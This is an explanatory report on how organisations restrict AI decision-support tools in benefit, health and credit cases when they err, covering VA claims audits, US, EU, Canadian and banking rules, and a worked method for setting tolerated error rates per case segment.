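# Performance thresholds and staged restrictions for AI tools that support case decisions: recommendation-only mode, expanded human review and rollback

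## What does an AI tool do in a case decision, and what can be changed while it is in use?

A decision-support tool is an AI system whose score, summary or recommendation feeds into a decision about one person's case. Public agencies use such tools for benefit claims and child-welfare referrals, hospitals and health insurers for treatment requests, and banks for loan applications. The tool may do very little, such as find the right page in a long medical file, or nearly everything. The same software can often do either, because the organisation that runs it decides what its output can trigger. If the tool starts to make too many mistakes, the organisation can stop it from acting on its own, have staff check more of its output, go back to an earlier version, or switch it off. It can do any of these for all cases or only for the kind of case where the mistakes occur.

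### A claim from intake to appeal

The disability programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a useful example because auditors have publicly examined it several times. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, a statement to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, reported that the programme paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and their families in fiscal year 2025. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide this kind of casework into intake, verification, analysis, decision and notification. An appeal may follow.

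Suppose a Navy veteran claims compensation for an illness. A tool called Automated Decision Support gathers evidence for the claims processor who will decide. It checks, for example, the veteran's dates of service and whether the veteran came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can create a presumption that service caused the illness. The processor then sees screens that mark requirements as satisfied, as a VA official explained in GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The official said the tool makes no decisions and will not deny a claim. It can still affect the decision, because a processor who trusts the summary on these screens has little reason to search for what it leaves out. The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, reported a 2023 finding by VA's inspector general that the tool had missed relevant information and that inaccurate decisions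 followed.

When the processor rates the illness, the software recommends a result. One calculator turns the processor's entries into a diagnostic code and a disability percentage, and another suggests the date from which payments should start. Both apply fixed rules, but a learned model would have the same role in the case. A processor who disagrees with the tool's recommendation can change it, which is called an override. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff overrode calculators and warning messages about 50,800 times in six months of 2024. Inspectors found that every calculator override they sampled was warranted, but they estimated that 37 percent of overrides of two kinds of warning message were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. Someone therefore has to review an override to find out whether the processor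 or the tool was right.

An AI tool can score cases to show which ones need attention. VA's Payment Redirect Fraud model flags changes to veterans' bank details that are likely to be fraudulent, and investigators examine them. Thomas cites VA figures showing that one or two changes in a thousand are fraudulent. Without a score, investigators would have to read hundreds of honest changes to find a fraudulent one.

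The decision letter comes last, and a veteran who disagrees with the decision can appeal. Even when the outcome is right, the decision or letter may be poorly documented, as happened in a separate VA system. For some claims by survivors of veterans whose deaths VA attributes to their service, software reads the application and the death certificate, grants the benefit, authorises payment and writes the letter, with no person involved. Claims it cannot grant go to staff. In its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that software made about 8,100 such grants in a year. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters failed to document the evidence as the law requires. Decisions and letters are part of the accountability trail, the records that let an outsider work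 out who or what decided a case, on what basis and under which operating mode.

The same audit estimated that at least 2 percent of the grants led to improper payments, some of them for deaths from conditions unrelated to military service. The survivors' system can make a wrongful award by granting a claim that should be refused, but it cannot make a wrongful denial, because it has authority only to grant claims. *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*, in U.S. Medicine, reported that a VA official had assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The assurance and the audit can both be correct, because survivors' claims concern a different benefit. The department can evidently give software different powers over different types of claims.

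### Five separate controls

An operating mode is the set of permissions in force: what the tool may do, which cases people check, what they see and which version runs. It combines five controls:

- who has authority to decide
- how many cases people check, and how thoroughly
- what the reviewer sees
- which version of the tool runs
- which segments of cases the tool covers

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions, each with its own scale from manual to automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, adds a distinction between what a system can do and what its owner allows. An organisation can give a capable system a low level of permission,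 and can lower that level later without changing the system.

Authority can rest with a person in every case, with the tool in every case, or with one or the other depending on the outcome, as with the survivors' claims. A tool can still do harm after its authority is taken away. Zheng and colleagues note that, at their decision-support level, advice "can indirectly degrade human decisions".

Human review varies in how thorough it is as well as in how many cases it covers. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes formal sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. An agency can have a person look at every case and still get only formal sign-off.

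Staff may see the tool's recommendation before they form their own view, afterwards, or only when it conflicts with theirs. The order matters because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

VA updates Automated Decision Support roughly every six to eight weeks, according to GovExec, so an error rate measured in the spring may describe a version no longer in use by summer.

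A segment is a subset of cases that the organisation measures separately, for example by claim type, language, office or demographic group. VA began Automated Decision Support with illnesses it presumes result from military service and has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse. Organisations also sort uses or cases into risk tiers by how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to undo. A tool might have authority to grant a small one-off payment but no authority over a child-welfare referral.

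### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency handles 20,000 claims a month with a tool that recommends whether to grant or deny each one. The tool wrongly recommends denial in 3 percent of the 18,000 standard claims (540 claims) and 13 percent of the 2,000 claims that include translated documents (260 claims). Overall, it wrongly recommends denial in 800 claims, or 4 percent.

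Claims with translated documents make up a tenth of the caseload and almost a third of the errors. The tolerated error rate is the highest error rate the tool may have in a segment and still keep its current role. Suppose the agency sets it between the tool's average error rate of 4 percent and its 13 percent rate on translated documents. The tool then passes if the agency checks only the average, but fails on translated documents if the agency checks each segment. To measure these rates, the agency needs an audit sample of randomly chosen cases that people decide again without having seen the tool's output.

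A wrongful recommendation harms a claimant only if reviewers don't correct it. The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that reviewers correct. At a catch rate of 50 percent, 130 of the 260 people with translated documents would still lose a benefit they should have. Whether that is bad depends partly on the unaided baseline, which is the error rate of staff who decide the same kind of case without the tool. Switching the tool off would raise the number of people wrongly refused from 130 to 300 a month if staff alone wrongly refused 15 percent of translated claims, but lower it to 80 if they wrongly refused 4 percent.

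Measured accuracy also depends on the unit counted. GovExec reports a dispute in Congress over two figures for the accuracy of VA's finished decisions, 94 percent by issue and 83.31 percent by claim. A claim can contain several issues, and one wrong issue makes the whole claim wrong. If errors were independent, about 83 percent of claims with three issues would be entirely right (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). The two figures can therefore both be correct, and a limit is undefined unless the agency names the unit. The constructed figures are for whole claims.

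### Where each restriction sits

Five restrictions are common in practice. In recommendation-only mode, the tool's output has no effect until a person makes the decision. Under expanded human review, people check more cases, or check them more thoroughly, than in normal operation. In shadow running, the agency stores the tool's output for measurement but does not show it to the people who decide. "Rollback" can mean either version rollback, which returns to an earlier version of the tool, or withdrawal, which returns to work without it. The agency can apply any of these restrictions to every segment or to one.

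| Restriction | Who decides | Checks | What reviewers see | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-only mode | A person, in every case | A person acts on every case, at no set depth | The tool's output | Unchanged |
| Expanded human review | Unchanged | More cases, or closer checks | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shadow running | A person, in every case | People work every case themselves | Nothing from the tool | Any, including a trial version |
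| Version rollback | Unchanged | Unchanged | Output of the earlier version | Earlier |
| Withdrawal | A person, in every case | People work every case themselves | Nothing, because no output exists | None |

These modes cannot all be ranked from mild to severe. One mode is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as strict on every control and stricter on one, which is not true of most pairs. Suppose the example agency can either reinstall last month's version for all claims or keep the current version and have staff check every claim with translated documents. Each option changes one control and leaves the other as it is, so neither is clearly stricter. If a recent update caused the trouble with translations, reinstalling the old version removes the cause. If the old version had the same fault, reinstalling it achieves nothing, while the extra checks would still bring all 260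 errors before staff but require 2,000 reviews a month. The agency can also do both at once, and no single level of severity would describe that combination.

The choice of version has no setting that is always stricter. For example, if the earlier version erred in 5 percent of translated claims and 4 percent of standard ones, going back to it for all claims would cut errors on translated claims from 260 to 100 but raise those on standard claims from 540 to 720, increasing the total from 800 to 820. Going back only for translated claims would reduce the total to 640. Both changes are called rollbacks, but whether a rollback helps depends on which claims it covers.

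Shadow running and withdrawal are the same to a claimant, because in both cases a person decides without the tool's advice. The tool keeps producing output only in shadow running, and the agency can use that output to tell whether the tool has recovered.

Combined restrictions already appear in the literature. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) prescribes "rollback and increase review frequency" for an AI agent whose performance has regressed. The rollback may apply to the agent's version or to its authority, because the paper also uses "roll back" for a cut in authority.

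Restrictions also differ in duration. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes temporary interventions, after which the system resumes its normal work, from lasting reconfigurations. An override affects one case, while a change of mode affects the cases that follow. This is a reason to set triggers in advance, meaning rules for which evidence starts which restriction.

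### Published schemes

Several authors have nevertheless proposed graded levels, and three recent schemes divide them very differently. Weber and Taneja assign each skill of an AI agent to one of four tiers. In the observe-only tier, the agent watches people work and produces no output. In the sandbox tier, a supervisor reviews every draft. In the draft tier, a person approves output before it has outside effects, and in the autonomous tier, the agent acts while people handle exceptions. Because each skill has its own tier, the scheme allows for something like segments. Moving a skill to another tier changes both the agent's authority and how its work is checked. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model scoring the quality of the answers, and did not test the tiers.

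*Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes a system with three states. As a "Silent Observer", it produces an answer and compares it with the person's without showing it. This is shadow running, unlike the observe-only tier of the Digital Apprentice, which leaves nothing to compare. As a "Skeptical Contestator", it shows its answer only after the person has decided, and only if the two disagree. As a "Deferring Surrogate", it decides, but defers to the person when it lacks evidence. The second state is the most relevant here because it changes what the reviewer sees and leaves authority with the person.

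They tested the scheme on 2,000 synthetic customer-support tickets. When 40 percent of later tickets had answers that had changed since an earlier, similar ticket, the final error rate was 9.5 to 10.5 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for a system without the three states. When 10 percent of later tickets had changed answers, the scheme had no advantage. The people in the test were simulated, and they accepted a disputed answer whenever a language model judged it correct. Real reviewers don't always do that, so the result is weak evidence of how staff would fare.

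The *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), a concept paper on healthcare, uses measured performance to assign a system a risk class. Low-risk systems have a human "on the loop", who monitors; medium-risk systems have a human "in the loop", who reviews output; and high-risk systems have a human "in command", who holds final authority. All three schemes tie authority to a measurement. Weber and Taneja use the rate at which people correct the output, Mazzoni and Failla use the rate at which the system's answers agree with people's final decisions, and the healthcare framework uses measures such as accuracy and recall. The healthcare framework gives the whole system one class, although the paper acknowledges that good overall performance can hide differences between subgroups. In the constructed example, the 2,000 claims with translated documents would get the level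 of oversight set by the 4 percent average.

No standard scheme exists. Zheng and colleagues use five levels of permission and accept that other organisations may want a different number. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) use three in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. Safin and Balta use two five-level scales, one for how far a system works without people and one for what it can access and change.

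Sources use different terms for human oversight and rank them differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a human in the loop and a human on the loop, but its third term is "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This is the loosest form of control in its list, whereas "in command" is the tightest in the healthcare framework. Thomas adopts a definition of "human in the loop" under which the AI only gives recommendations or input and a person makes the final decision. An agency that promises a human in the loop in this sense has settled only one control, authority. It still has to specify how closely that person reads the file, whether they see the recommendation first, and which version of the tool produced it.

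## What do current rules require when a tool performs badly?

Four sets of rules are directly relevant to these tools: a White House memorandum for US federal agencies, the AI Act in the European Union, a Treasury Board directive in Canada, and supervisors' guidance for US banks. Each sorts uses of AI by risk and calls for some response when a tool goes wrong. None states an error rate at which a tool must lose its role or sets out a series of steps between normal use and switching the tool off. They differ on whether they cover a tool that only gives advice, which matters to any agency considering recommendation-only mode as a remedy.

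### High-impact AI in US agencies

The rules for US agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which it issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in effect divides AI into two risk tiers, high-impact AI and everything else. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights, health, or access to credit or government services.

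OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding requests for federal benefits, detecting fraud in them and allocating care under public insurance. Translation is on the list when it directly informs an agency decision. If the benefits agency in the constructed example used AI to translate claimants' documents, the translation could be high-impact separately from the tool that recommends grant or denial. An agency can depart from the presumption, but an official has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

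The memorandum does not cover software that follows only rules written by people. VA's rating calculators therefore appear to be exempt, however often they err, although the memorandum could cover a machine-learning model that does the same job.

OMB requires minimum practices for high-impact uses. Before deployment, the agency must test the tool and write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it through testing and periodic human review "where feasible", in a way that can detect changes to the tool or the conditions of its use. It must provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. It must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance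 to appeal, "when appropriate". These qualifiers leave much to the agency's judgement.

M-25-21 is stricter about missing safeguards than about poor performance. If a high-impact use lacks the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. If the tool is not performing "at an appropriate level", which OMB does not define, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed, and must stop using it if it cannot properly mitigate the risk. An agency must therefore discontinue an accurate tool that has no impact assessment, but it may keep a tool that wrongly recommends denial in 13 percent of translated claims if it monitors the tool, records the problem and can defend its mitigations as adequate.

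The memorandum allows two formal exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular application after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and normally publish a summary. A claimant can't enforce any of this, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

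### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, its report on what followed.

VA reported far more than the other agencies that gave details. It filled in the compliance fields in its public inventory for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them from deployment back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. This report uses "withdrawal" for a tool that leaves service. FedScoop described the four as "rolled back", but its account doesn't mention a return to an earlier version. The case is evidence that a compliance deadline can take tools out of use. Because the account doesn't mention error rates either, the case isn't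 evidence about whether measured performance has the same effect.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

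Other agencies reclassified some uses from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records-management system, and the Department of Energy did it for Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general office products, so the new label may well be right. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had not posted updates by the time the article was published.

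FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several kinds of changes in the update DHS published in July. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk-management entries it had previously filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the department had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, which rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", used in screening, was upgraded to high-impact.

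These changes look alike in an inventory but affect cases very differently. Retiring the Hurricane Score means that officers no longer see it. Reclassifying a tool does not change its operating mode, so the same staff can go on seeing the same output, but the agency no longer has to monitor the tool under M-25-21. The number of tools that "left the high-impact list" therefore does not measure how strictly agencies respond to bad performance.

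Waivers have been rare. The Department of Energy had one in use, which waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Waivers may become more common at DHS, whose revised AI directive took effect in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy. On a plain reading, M-25-21's own conditions for waivers should therefore still apply to high-impact uses, although someone would have to insist on applying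 them.

### Does an advisory tool escape the rules?

Many of the reclassifications depend on the words "principal basis". An agency can argue that if a person always makes the decision, the tool's output is only one input and the use is not high-impact. Under that argument, moving a tool to recommendation-only mode would also release the agency from the duty to monitor it, possibly just after finding that it performed badly.

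The text gives some support for this. In a footnote, OMB accepts that AI can be part of the process in a presumed high-impact category without meeting the definition of high-impact, because its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision. DHS has relied on this point for its surveillance towers, which detect people near the border and alert agents (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). It classed the towers as not high-impact on the ground that the AI merely alerts agents to something it was trained to detect.

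Other parts of the memorandum support the opposite reading. OMB states that a high-impact determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight", and it includes risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision among those agencies must manage. OMB also wrote "*a* principal basis", and a decision can have more than one. Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward and is a committed critic of the department, argues that border agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go, and they never learn what the system did not flag. The same applies to whatever a benefits tool leaves out of its summary of a file.

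The most detailed official attempt to settle the matter concerns hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum of 27 August from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, concludes that several common uses, including screening résumés and summarising candidates, are generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the underlying data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, the justification for the decision is the official's review rather than the AI output.

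OPM explicitly says that this is not a general exemption for advisory tools. It calls the test "functional, not formal". If officials in practice ratify the output without reviewing the record themselves, the use is high-impact even if a review step exists on paper. The use is also high-impact if an official's written reasons for rejecting a candidate merely restate the AI's reasons. For résumé screening, OPM also expects the agency to establish the tool's accuracy through sampling, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant. An agency that meets these conditions has to keep measuring the tool, regardless of how it is labeled.

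One of OPM's conditions is that an official working from the original documents would reach the same decision. An agency can check this with its audit sample. In the constructed example, the condition fails in the 130 translated claims a month where reviewers let a wrongful denial through. OPM does not say how many failures make the whole use high-impact, but its model form provides for a new determination if audits show that the review controls are not working as documented, and a low catch rate shows that.

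Meeting the condition also takes a lot of staff time, because an official who really reads the whole file for each case does much of the work that the tool was supposed to save. An agency under pressure to decide faster has a strong incentive to do a quick review and record it as a full one, and the paperwork may look the same.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the guidance overall but found this part worrying. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries pointed out that a tool can assess, summarise and recommend candidates, clearly affecting who gets the job, and still be exempt from the minimum practices. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, instead described agencies as "overly cautious" because they had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

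On balance, the texts support a narrow exemption from the high-impact tier for tools whose output a person reviews substantively and independently; a signature alone is not enough. The weakness is that each agency classifies its own tools, and OMB sees the determinations on request. A benefits agency should also be careful about applying OPM's conclusions, which concern hiring and are not official OMB determinations. M-25-21 prevails wherever they conflict with it.

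### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has four levels of risk, from prohibited practices to minimal risk, and most of its duties for case-decision tools apply at the high-risk level. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk purposes, also covers public authorities' assessments of eligibility for essential benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

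An advisory role does not by itself exempt a tool from the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including when it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers limited jobs, such as narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work, and never applies to a system that profiles individuals. A tool that sorts incoming documents might qualify, but one that recommends whether to grant a particular person's claim would have great difficulty qualifying, regardless of who signs the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system also covers listed systems that "assist in making decisions".

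The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 mainly covers design and requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that buys a tool with an override button but gives reviewers only two minutes per file would have a problem under Article 26, even if the tool met Article 14.

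Article 72 requires the provider to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data, including data from deployers, throughout the AI system's life. If the provider has reason to consider that the AI system does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to act immediately to bring the system into conformity, or to withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Releasing a repaired version could satisfy this requirement, and so in principle could returning to an earlier version that conformed.

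Article 26(5) sets the equivalent duties for deployers, who must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights of the kind defined in Article 79, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. For a serious incident, it must notify the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

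The only restriction named in Article 26(5) is suspension, which applies to "the use of that system", with no mention of segments. Suspending the whole system would be broader than necessary if a fault were confined to translated documents. Below the legal threshold for suspension, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for human oversight, so an agency could choose to expand human review or limit the tool to recommendations. Once it had reason to believe that the threshold had been reached, it could not safely substitute extra checks for suspension.

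The Act also sets no maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. A deployer can compare the tool's accuracy in its own audit sample with the declared figure. But if the provider declares only an average, the comparison can miss a group of cases on which the tool performs badly.

None of these duties yet applies to the systems listed in Annex III. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European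 standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the others.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reform "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the reform only gives the EU more time. The delay affects people with cases pending now, because until December 2027 an EU benefits agency has no duty under Article 26(5) to suspend a tool that starts to fail. Other law still applies, including data-protection limits on decisions made solely by automated means.

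### Canada and US banks

Canada comes closest to prescribing an operating mode. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and revised in 2025, covers federal systems that assist officials' judgement as well as those that replace it. Advisory tools are therefore in scope, and the American argument that a tool is exempt because its output is not the principal basis for a decision has little force.

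A federal department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The levels reflect how serious a decision's effects are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. Effects are typically brief and reversible at Level I, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must define where people are involved in the process.

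Recommendation-only mode is therefore the most permissive mode available at the two higher levels. This limit depends on the stakes of the decision, so even a Level III system with a low error rate may not decide alone. Similarly, more frequent errors do not move a Level II system to Level III, because the level measures the effect of decisions. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule, but the directive sets no error rate at which a person must take over.

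The relevant guidance for US banks is SR 26-2, supervisory guidance on model risk from April 2026. Under it, banks should manage a model according to its materiality, which is roughly how much the bank relies on the model and how much damage it could do if it were wrong, and respond when its performance deteriorates. The guidance is non-binding and excludes generative AI. It would therefore cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises the applicant's file for a loan officer, even if the summary had more influence on the decision.

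Its 2011 predecessor, SR 11-7, gives a better idea of what a graduated response can look like in banking. It suggested limiting how a bank uses a model, monitoring the model more closely, adjusting or revising it, and supplementing its results with other information. These measures correspond fairly well to narrowing the segments a tool covers, changing the version and expanding human review. SR 11-7 left the choice among them to the bank and gave no order for trying them.

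Ranking models by materiality can understate the risk to the people they affect. SR 11-7 described the harm from a bad model mainly as financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. A model that wrongly refuses small loans to creditworthy applicants may cost the bank very little, so a bank that looked only at its own losses would rank it as low-risk. The AI Act classifies the same model as high-risk because of how it can affect applicants.

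### The constructed example under each regime

Suppose the example agency's audit sample confirms the 13 percent error rate on translated claims. In the United States, if the use is high-impact, the agency must adopt appropriate mitigations and have a plan to discontinue the tool if it does not perform at an appropriate level. It could meet these duties by having staff check every translated claim or by no longer using the tool for those claims. It could also reclassify the tool, arguing that the extra checks make staff's judgement the real basis of the decision. Under OPM's functional test, that argument would succeed only if the checks worked.

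From December 2027, an EU agency in the same position would have to decide whether 260 wrongful recommendations a month amount to a risk to fundamental rights. If so, it would have to suspend the tool and notify the provider and the authorities. A tool that does much worse on translated documents may disadvantage people by ethnic origin, so the agency would be unwise to assume there is no such risk. A Canadian department would first check the impact level. If losing the benefit would be hard to reverse, a person should already have been deciding every claim, and the finding would be a reason to examine how those people use the recommendations.

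No regime specifies whether 13 percent is too high or whether 5 percent would be acceptable. Numerical limits exist elsewhere in regulation. The Basel zones, for instance, classify banks' market-risk models by how often trading losses exceed the forecast, but there is no counterpart for benefit claims. An agency that wants a limit for translated claims has to set one itself and be able to defend it.

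## What error rate should be tolerated in each segment?

An agency can set a limit by working out how many errors a tool can make before it does more harm than staff would do without it. That number depends on how often staff make errors on their own and on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The agency also has to audit enough cases in each segment to tell whether the tool meets the limit there.

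### A limit from the costs of error

Suppose staff alone wrongly deny 4 percent of claims and wrongly award 6 percent. Both figures are shares of all claims. The agency judges a wrongful denial to be five times as bad as a wrongful award, so in every 100 claims staff do 26 units of harm (4 × 5 for the denials and 6 × 1 for the awards). A tool that cuts wrongful awards to 1 percent does 1 unit of harm through them. That leaves 25 units before the tool is as harmful as staff, which is 5 wrongful denials at 5 units each. The tool therefore breaks even at 5 percent wrongful denials. In general:

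break-even limit = staff's wrongful denials + (staff's wrongful awards − tool's wrongful awards) ÷ weight

The limit would be 6.5 percent with a weight of 2 and 4.5 percent with a weight of 10. As long as the tool makes fewer wrongful awards than staff do, the limit cannot fall below staff's own 4 percent at any weight. If the tool made more of them, say 8 percent, the limit at a weight of 5 would fall to 3.6 percent.

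Statistics can't determine how much weight each kind of error should get. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, build their tests around a tolerated drop in performance but leave the size of that drop to the user and the application. The harm an error causes differs a lot between uses. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a method for auditing clinical risk models, give priority to missed cases in sepsis warning because delayed treatment can kill, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary antibiotics and tired staff. In a benefits agency, a wrongful denial can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful award mostly costs the agency money, though the claimant may have to repay it.

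People who depend on benefits have an interest in how errors are weighted, and many distrust the use of AI in benefit decisions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on benefit recipients, even a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI. The study recommends including vulnerable groups in the development of such systems. As part of that, it would be sensible to ask them how bad a wrongful denial is.

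The break-even calculation also doesn't account for who bears the harm. In an agency with 20,000 claims a month, staff alone would make 800 wrongful denials and 1,200 wrongful awards. At the break-even point, the tool makes 1,000 wrongful denials and 200 wrongful awards. Both total 5,200 units, but with the tool, 200 more people a month are denied a benefit they should have, and they gain nothing from the 1,000 fewer overpayments.

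Raising the weight on wrongful denials means that more overpayments must be avoided to offset each one, but enough avoided overpayments can always offset another wrongful denial. An agency that thinks this trade is wrong needs a separate cap on wrongful denials. The natural cap is the rate for unaided staff, here 4 percent, so that the tool does not increase the number of people wrongly refused. The agency would then have to restrict a tool with a 4.5 percent wrongful denial rate, even though it would do 23.5 units of harm per 100 claims, compared with 26 for staff. Giving up that reduction in harm seems justified for benefits people live on, but harder to justify for small one-off payments.

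These limits assume that every recommendation becomes a decision. If reviewers corrected half of the tool's wrongful denials, the tool could recommend twice as many before the final decisions reached the limit. An agency should allow for this only if it has measured the share of wrongful denials that reviewers correct in that segment. On translated documents, the tool would exceed the limit even if reviewers corrected half, because 6.5 percent of those claimants would still be wrongly refused.

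### When staff do badly too

The unaided baseline can differ between segments as much as the tool's error rate does. If staff alone wrongly refuse 15 percent of claims with translated documents, and the other figures stay the same, the formula gives a limit of 16 percent for that segment, and the tool's 13 percent would be three points below it.

There is a good argument for accepting this result. When staff are that error-prone, withdrawing the tool would lead to more wrongful refusals, and their errors are no less harmful than the tool's.

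But setting the looser limit means accepting the 15 percent error rate as unavoidable, when the cause may be a shortage of competent translators. Comparing the tool only with current practice ignores the agency's other options, such as paying for better translations. The looser limit would also give the people the agency already serves worst the weakest protection against the tool's errors.

Both arguments are partly right. The agency can keep the same limit for translated claims as for similar claims without translations, so an error rate of 13 percent still leads to a restriction, and use the segment's own baseline to choose which restriction to apply. Closer checks make sense if staff do worse alone, but withdrawing the tool becomes a serious option if they do much better.

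All of this assumes the agency knows the baseline error rate for each segment. The agency has to estimate that rate from decisions staff made without seeing the tool's output, and check those decisions as strictly as it checks the tool's.

### Averages and the choice of segments

With a 5 percent limit, the tool in the constructed example passes overall, with an average error rate of 4 percent, but fails on translated claims, where the rate is 13 percent. Translated claims are only 10 percent of the caseload, so their error rate could rise to 23 percent before the average reached 5 percent. If they were 1 percent of the caseload, the tool could wrongly recommend denial in all of them and the average would still be just under 4 percent.

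Roy and colleagues cite a study of models that read chest X-rays. The models performed well overall but missed disease most often in patients who belonged to several minority groups at once.

A segment is worth measuring separately if there is reason to think the tool errs more there or its errors do more harm. This may be true of translated, handwritten or badly scanned documents, because they give the tool different input. It may also be true of newly added claim types and groups protected by discrimination law. It helps if staff can identify the segment at intake, because the agency can then restrict the tool for those claims alone. Staff can identify a translated document, but the agency often has no record of a claimant's ethnicity and could hardly route claims by it if it did. If measurement reveals a problem for an ethnic group, the agency has to trace it to something it can change.

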